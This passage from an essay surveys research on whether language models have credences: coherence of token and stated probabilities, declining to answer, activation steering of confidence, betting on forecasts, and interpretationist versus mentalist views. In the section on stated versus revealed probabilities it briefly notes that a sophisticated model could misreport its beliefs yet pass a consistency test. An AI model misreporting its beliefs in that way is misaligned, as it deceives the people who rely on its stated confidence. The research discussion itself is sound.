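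This sum has as many positive terms as negative ones, and people's answers to it average close to zero. When a sum has extra positive terms, people's answers are too high, and the models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but no model was perfectly coherent.

A newer test uses almost exactly the measure that Hofweber and his co-authors propose. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items with three possible labels each. For instance, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the model answered "Is it true that the label is X?" and the same question with "not X". The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The sum of the resulting probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480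 pairs, "no" was more probable than "yes" for both questions.

Unrelated tokens did not cause the error in the token probabilities, since "yes" and "no" typically had about 97% of the probability between them. Random variation did not explain it either, because it would have produced an error of only about 0.006. When the model stated its probabilities as numbers instead, the average error was 0.122. The two measures also erred in opposite directions, so they can't both be accurate readings of the same credences. On average, the token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to less than 1, while the stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1.

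The same researchers tested Jev, a model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text. Its average error on negation was only 0.064. But when they asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1, so a model can do fairly well on negation and still break other rules of probability.

*OptimismBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Three of the five models it tested in English, including Claude Opus 4.6, never rated "A and B" as more probable than A, and the worst model did so in 10% of cases. Yet when probabilities should have changed steadily with a dose, all five models put them in the wrong order in 28% to 33% of cases.

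The strongest current models do much better, at least on one demanding test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past reports, and asked about a claim the source had made. Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the source is careful. It also thinks the claim is 0.9 likely to be true if the source is careful and 0.5 likely if it is careless. Then it should give the claim a probability of

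0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the models could not adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%.

These results show that stated probabilities can be coherent, or at least very nearly so. They are weaker evidence that the models have credences. The models reasoned before they answered, and all seven were nearly perfect on the simpler items that stated every number, but a spreadsheet, which has no credences, would be too. In the more relevant items, the records used words like "usually" and the models had to choose their own numbers. Most models did well on simple items of this kind, but some did badly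 when a claim had several connected parts. A few models also made errors on such claims when every number was given.

### Is incoherence built into next-word prediction?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a model's stated probabilities are bound to be incoherent even if its token probabilities are coherent. Suppose a key may be in the left room, the right room or somewhere else, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely the key is to be in each place.

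| | Probability of the hypothesis | Left | Right | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. But if the model always outputs its most probable answer, its answers will be 30% for the left room, 40% for the right room and 30% for one or the other. A rational person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages, which add up correctly.

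The incoherent answers would also lose the model money if it bet on them. Suppose each winning bet pays 100 dollars. The model would buy a bet on the left room for 30 dollars and one on the right room for 40, and sell a bet on "left or right" for 30. Wherever the key is, the payouts cancel out and the model loses 40 dollars. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Sampling answers according to their probabilities makes the incoherence worse, because the model may then contradict itself on a single question.

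Goldstein finds the same problem with choices. If a model gives enough probability to different rankings of three options, it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. He thinks the underlying problem is that choosing the most likely continuation of a text differs from choosing the act with the best expected results. A model's internal states might be coherent, but he thinks they would not be beliefs unless they combined with desires to produce coherent action.

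The argument depends on the model remaining uncertain about which percentage to output. Goldstein thinks training encourages this uncertainty, since people write different things about how likely events are. However, a model that reasons first could work out the weighted average and then give nearly all its probability to "21%", and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so. Goldstein also accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. But Potash asked the questions in separate conversations, and the best models' answers agreed to within about two points. So the argument explains how incoherence can arise, but not how large it will be. Goldstein leaves open how widespread it is.

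Training can also reduce incoherence in the token probabilities themselves. For *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language whose sentences could only state which of two objects came first in an order. The training texts came from simulated authors who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. The researchers hid the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and treated the model's probability for the missing word as its degree of belief. Since only two words could fill the gap, most of the problems with bridge principles did not arise.

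After pretraining, Betz and Richardson's models gave a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to 1, but they broke other rules. Some failed more than 15% of the tests of transitivity (if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c). A group of people who are each consistent can break the same rule when it votes on each comparison separately. Each model then wrote texts based on its strongest beliefs and trained on them, mixed with some of the original texts, which made its probabilities much more coherent. When Betz and Richardson added a new fact that contradicted the original texts, the models accepted it and partly adjusted their other beliefs to fit. They call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". The result shows that word prediction can produce this degree of coherence with suitable training. It doesn't show that existing chatbots have learned it, because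 ordinary models have far more ways to express a claim.

### How much incoherence is too much?

People's probability judgments are incoherent too, and we don't conclude that people have no credences. Requiring perfect coherence would be absurd, since even the nearly coherent probabilities that Dies and colleagues estimated with probes are almost never perfectly coherent.

Goldstein replies that human incoherence has a different explanation from a language model's. If an organism maximised expected utility 95% of the time and acted at random otherwise, its credences and desires would still explain most of what it did. Human errors may likewise come from noise or particular biases. A language model's errors, he argues, are not deviations from an underlying tendency to maximise utility, because the model simply follows its token probabilities. But this doesn't explain what determines those probabilities.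 Internal credences might be part of the explanation, just as a person's opinions can help explain her behaviour even though neurons produce it.

Zhu and Griffiths describe a theory that shows how coherent credences could lead to incoherent answers. A person draws N samples from memory or imagination, then combines them with a prior that pulls her answer towards 0.5. If her underlying probability is θ and the strength of the prior is β, her average answer is

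(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose N = 8, β = 1, and her underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for rain or cold. These are coherent, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. But her average answers will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two add up to 0.60 rather than 0.50. The theory predicts the size and direction of her errors, so it can be tested. Zhu and Griffiths think a theory of this kind may also explain the models' answers, but they note that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce a similar pattern of errors, so the pattern alone is not evidence of coherent credences.

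The credence hypothesis is therefore compatible with a lot of incoherence if a few fixed biases explain it. In the test with three labels, a model gave nine yes-or-no answers about each of 160 items, or 1,440 answers. A coherent model would need only two credences per item, or 320 in total, because the third follows from the other two. Adding one fixed bias for each of the three forms of question gives 323 numbers to explain 1,440 answers. The credences would explain nothing if every answer needed a separate correction.

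Jev is closer to the first case, since most of its error on negation came from a general tendency to give statements about single labels too much probability. Qwen's token probabilities are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's average error on negation was 0.477 for "entailment" but about 0.1 for "contradiction", so a single bias for each form of question would not explain the difference.

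Asking the same question in different words can separate unstable answers from a lasting inconsistency. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average. When the wording changed, GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's often stayed on the same side. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's errors but would not remove Gemini's. A defender of the credence hypothesis can treat GLM's errors as noise but needs a further explanation for Gemini's.

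Whether the remaining error matters depends on what we want to predict. In the earlier search for an object, a model should start on the left only if its credence that the object is there is above 5/6 (about 0.83). If its credence is 0.94, an error of two percentage points makes no difference. But suppose it gives 0.94 to the object being on the left and 0.35 to it not being there. The first answer implies that the model should start on the left, while the second implies a credence of 0.65, so it should start on the right. The two answers add up to 1.29 instead of 1, and that error of 0.29 is about the average for Qwen's token probabilities. With an error that large, we could not use the answers to predict where the model would search.

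## Does one degree of confidence guide what a model says and does?

Even perfectly coherent percentages would not be credences if they made no difference to what a model does. On the mentalist view, the woman's credence in rain helps cause her to take an umbrella. A language model makes a similarly simple choice when it either answers a question or declines. If the goal is to avoid mistakes, it should decline when it is unsure.

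### Declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. One question was who received an engineering award in 2010, and the wrong answers included Linus Pauling and Golden Gate.

In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice and adjusted it so that it roughly matched the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models could not yet decline to answer, so a decision to decline could not have influenced either measure. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

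In the second phase, the researchers added the option to decline and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o now declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. If c is its confidence in the first phase, the curve that best fits its choices is

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.87c − 2.75)).

This gives a 69% chance of declining when c is 0.4 and a 24% chance when c is 0.8.

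A learned pattern could explain this too. GPT-4o might have learned that people often reply "I don't know" to certain kinds of question, such as those about obscure awards, and it could follow that pattern without being more or less confident of any answer. To test this, Kumaran and his co-authors measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs and how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and they computed ten numbers that summarised its topic and wording. When they put all the predictors in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

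This is good evidence against the simplest version of the pattern-based explanation. But the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the measure of wording they came from, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 questions, so GPT-4o may have relied on subtler patterns. Confidence alone also scored only 0.11 as a predictor, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the average rate of declining and 1 is perfect, though none of the alternatives scored more than 0.02.

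### Turning confidence up and down

The third phase tested whether confidence causes the choice, using activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they calculated the margin

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of declining).

The researchers took 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average activity on the two groups. They then added or subtracted this vector while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

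Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes, as we would expect if high confidence made it attempt questions it knew less about.

The steering could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. To separate these, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. One unit of steering raised the margin by 0.11, and each unit of margin changed the log-odds of declining by −5.15. Multiplying these gives an effect through the margin of about −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. Changes in the rule accounted for another 26%. Controlling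 for difficulty raised the margin's share to 71%.

However, the margin includes the probability of declining, so the steering vector may partly encode a general tendency to answer. A quiz contestant who becomes bolder will attempt more questions without being more sure of the answers. The mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it measures confidence by the change in that same margin. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it declined exactly when the margin was negative. Anything that made it stop declining a question, including boldness, had to raise the margin on that question.

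The probability of the best answer also rose, but this could happen without any change in how the answers compare. Suppose Gemma gives the four answers probabilities of 0.37, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08, and declining 0.25. If steering only lowers the probability of declining to 0.05, and the others grow in proportion, the best answer rises to 0.47, but its share of the probability among the four answers stays at 49%. If steering had made Gemma surer of its answer, this share should have risen.

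The vector probably combined confidence in an answer with willingness to give one. Judging by the group averages, the best answer had about 73% of the probability among the four answers for high-margin questions, compared with 40% for low-margin questions. A vector built from the first phase, in which Gemma could not decline, would better separate confidence from willingness. The researchers preferred the second phase because they wanted to steer the states Gemma uses when it can decline.

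### Confidence or readiness to commit?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises the same problem for the confidence that models state. Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep or withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran scored the first by how often a kept answer had higher confidence than a withdrawn one, and the second by how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence scored 0.16 higher, on average, for withdrawal than for correctness, while the two scores for token probabilities did not reliably differ. For the four models that did not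 reason before answering, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers a model would withdraw, with a median score of 0.64, but it did not predict which answers were right, with a score of 0.49.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted whether the model would later withdraw it with a score of 0.94, although nobody had yet told the model that it could. A probe for correctness scored only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withdrew its answers, which is some evidence that the state behind the reports affects behaviour.

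This state could still be a credence, since an overconfident person's credences are also a poor guide to the truth. But readiness to commit depends on how bad a mistake would be. If researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer, a model's readiness to commit should fall, while its credence should stay the same.

The fourth phase of the earlier experiment comes close to this test. Kumaran and his co-authors told GPT-4o to decline to answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the model's confidence in the first phase had effects of similar size on whether it declined (1.03 and 1.09), and no other predictor had an effect above 0.22. So GPT-4o's choices depended on both, as they should if its confidence was a credence.

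It did not apply the standard accurately, though. With confidence c measured in percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was roughly

T = 1.80c − 97.6.

When its confidence was 80%, the model should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 other wordings and used the one that made it decline most readily at the highest threshold.

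Other models instead guess too often. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when its credence is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering when the penalties were high and lost many points as a result. Their stated confidence was often informative enough that they could have used it to decide when to decline, but they mostly failed to do so.

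### Bets against a model's own forecasts

A credence should guide many kinds of choice besides whether to decline. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet, use a search tool and respond to a user who disagrees.

They first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin when a market put the probability of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bets. The models then forecast real events from the prediction site Metaculus and, separately, bet on them at the market's odds. Suppose a model gives an event a probability p of 0.8 and the market gives it m = 0.6. The model should bet that the event will happen. If its utility is the logarithm of its money, the best share of its money to stake is

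(p − m) / (1 − m) = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Each model chose the side favoured by its own forecasts at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose against their own forecasts in a majority of cases.

The models saw the market's probability, which is evidence about the event, only when they placed their bets. A sensible forecaster who had said 80% might come down to 70% after learning that the market's probability was 60%. She should still bet that the event will happen, but with less money. Learning from the market could therefore explain cautious bets, but not bets on the wrong side. The bets were not random either, since the models usually chose the same side whether the researchers asked them to maximise money or its logarithm.

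In the other two experiments, the models did somewhat better. They tended to use the search tool more when their confidence was low, and to change low-confidence answers more readily when a user said those answers were wrong. Both tendencies were moderate, and some combinations of model and confidence measure showed no relation between confidence and searching.

Across the experiments, better-calibrated confidence was barely more consistent with what a model did, with an average correlation of 0.17 between calibration and consistency. This makes sense because confidence can match how often a model is right without affecting what the model does.

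Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the mismatch. Their measures of confidence may miss the state the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to act on. They suspect both are partly right. Only the second is a serious problem for the credence hypothesis.

### When a decision reveals more than the stated probability

If a stated probability is the credence that guides a decision, it should reflect all the information about the question that the model uses to decide. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this into a test. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in a third of them. If half of the patients it diagnoses have the disease, but only 20% of the others do, the model's decisions must reflect information that its 30% estimate left out.

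Given the stated probability p, the model's decision a should be independent of θ, whether the patient is ill. Yamin and his co-authors add a second requirement, that a higher p should shift the model's choices towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Neither requirement assumes anything about how much weight the model gives to missed diagnoses or false alarms. The researchers prove that, without such an assumption, stated probabilities and choices alone can't support a stronger test than these two requirements together. A model that meets both behaves like some roughly rational agent whose credence is the stated probability.

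They tested four model versions on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations failed the first requirement, but the failures were small for the strongest models. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting disease by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning and 15% for Llama-4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly passed the second requirement, one clearly failed it and six were borderline.

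A model that fails the first requirement may still have a credence. A doctor might say "30%" whenever her credence is between 25% and 35%, and treat everyone for whom it is above 30%. Her decisions would then reveal more than her words, because she rounds her credence when she reports it. Passing doesn't prove that a model has the credence it states, either. The researchers point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

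### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for imprecise reports by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of one hidden number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient (for example, a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure) has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

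For each case, a model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain yes-or-no choice, and the remaining 12 put four probability thresholds in three different ways. For the threshold of one third, for example, the prompts were equivalent to:

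- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Screen or don't screen, given that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that maximises expected points should take the bet when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 1/3.

Let z be the hidden number for a case. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of a "yes" to decision j follows

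logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j above 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The constant α_j affects how high z must be before the model tends to say yes, and β_j affects how sharply its choices change. With α_j = 1.39 and β_j = 2, for example, the model says yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when it is 1/3 and 80% when it is 0.5. When a prompt asks for a probability, the reports scatter around z itself.

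They estimated the constants from one set of cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by the fraction of case pairs ranked in the right order, so chance is 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.80 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

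For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive success. They also acted close to the thresholds in the prompts, whereas weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision about screening. The weaker models may have had a graded state that they did not reliably convert into choices. These results may differ from those of Pal and colleagues partly because Smolin and Wilder included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, but the tasks also differed.

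### Does the number measure belief or evidence?

Each patient's profile was the same in all 16 prompts, so z might describe the evidence in the profile rather than anything the model believes. A model could have three separate habits: recommending screening for anyone with at least three risk factors, accepting a bet on anyone with at least four, and reporting a probability of 5% per risk factor. The number of risk factors would then predict all its answers, even though nothing inside the model represented how likely the disease was.

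We can't answer this objection just by showing that z changes with the evidence, because a credence should do that too. We need to know whether the evidence affects one internal estimate that then guides all the answers, or affects each answer separately.

The best support for a common estimate comes from tests on unfamiliar prompts. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two of the three wordings of the thresholds and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three subject areas. For the most capable language models, the predictions stayed very accurate even when both the wording and the subject were new. Separate habits could produce this result only if each happened to switch at the right probability, for four thresholds, three wordings and three subjects. A single estimate that the language model compares with the threshold in the prompt explains why the switches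 occur at the right probabilities in all these cases.

Even so, the estimate might exist only in what the model writes. The models were always prompted to reason first, so a model could write that the risk is about 15%, compare that figure with the threshold and choose. Such a choice would not show that the network had a degree of belief before it began to write.

Smolin and Wilder did not look inside the models. Kumaran and his co-authors did, but they steered only one kind of choice. An experiment that combined the two approaches would be more informative. Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% risk of kidney disease, and researchers change its internal activity until it reports 30%. If the change affected a credence, the model should now choose screening at a threshold of 20% and accept a bet on the disease that wins 4 points or loses 1. Its choices at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3% should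 stay the same. A general tendency to say yes would be unlikely to change only the first two choices.

### Whose credence is it?

A model has the same parameters in every conversation, but it can reason differently each time. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage preceded them. For example, if the 25 probabilities for a patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences between passages would account for a standard deviation of about 7 points.

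This also shows that z depends on more than the evidence in the case, since the patient's profile was the same each time. Answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. But answers that followed different passages still had some predictive value for one another, so some of a model's beliefs seem to stay the same across conversations while others vary.

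It may therefore be wrong to say without qualification that a model is 75% confident. Suppose a model reasons its way to a credence of 0.9 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* in half its conversations, and 0.5 in the other half. Its average credence is 0.7, but it doesn't have that credence in any conversation. If researchers sampled one "true" or "false" answer from each of many conversations, and the model answered "true" with a probability equal to its credence, about 70% of the answers would be "true". The researchers might wrongly conclude that the model was always moderately confident.

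The credence in a particular conversation matters most to a user deciding whether to trust an answer there. An average over many conversations is more useful to a developer who wants to know what training has done to the model. Smolin and Wilder also mention the possibility that beliefs belong to a persona the model adopts, which could last through many conversations without being present in all of them, but their experiment did not test this.

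### Is successful prediction enough?

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder describes a similar view held by Daniel Dennett. On this view, we treat something as at least somewhat rational and suppose that it believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. If it behaves as we would then predict, it has beliefs.

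On this view, having a belief consists in being predictable in this way, so predictive success is not just evidence of a hidden belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness or intelligence.

An interpretationist could therefore take Smolin and Wilder's results as a strong case that the best models have credences about the patients and players in the tests. The case is less clear for models whose bets contradict their forecasts, since the definition leaves open how much irrationality is too much. The results also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and for most of these decisions the prompts specified what the models should aim for.

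A mentalist asks for more, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. If a doctor answered all 16 prompts for every possible patient and someone stored her answers in a table, one number per patient would predict the table's answers as well as it predicted hers. But the number would measure the doctor's credence, and nothing in the table would be more or less confident. An interpretationist could reply that the table would fail on questions the doctor had never answered, or could accept that a complete enough table has beliefs. The mentalist thinks even a complete table would lack beliefs, because no internal degree of belief would help cause its answers.

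Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs in a model's internal activity are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour instead. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences are an example. A mentalist can agree that behaviour is the better evidence at present, but would still see the experiment that raises a patient's reported risk from 12% to 30% as a test of whether the model has a credence at all. An interpretationist would think it shows only how the model produces behaviour that already counts as having a credence.
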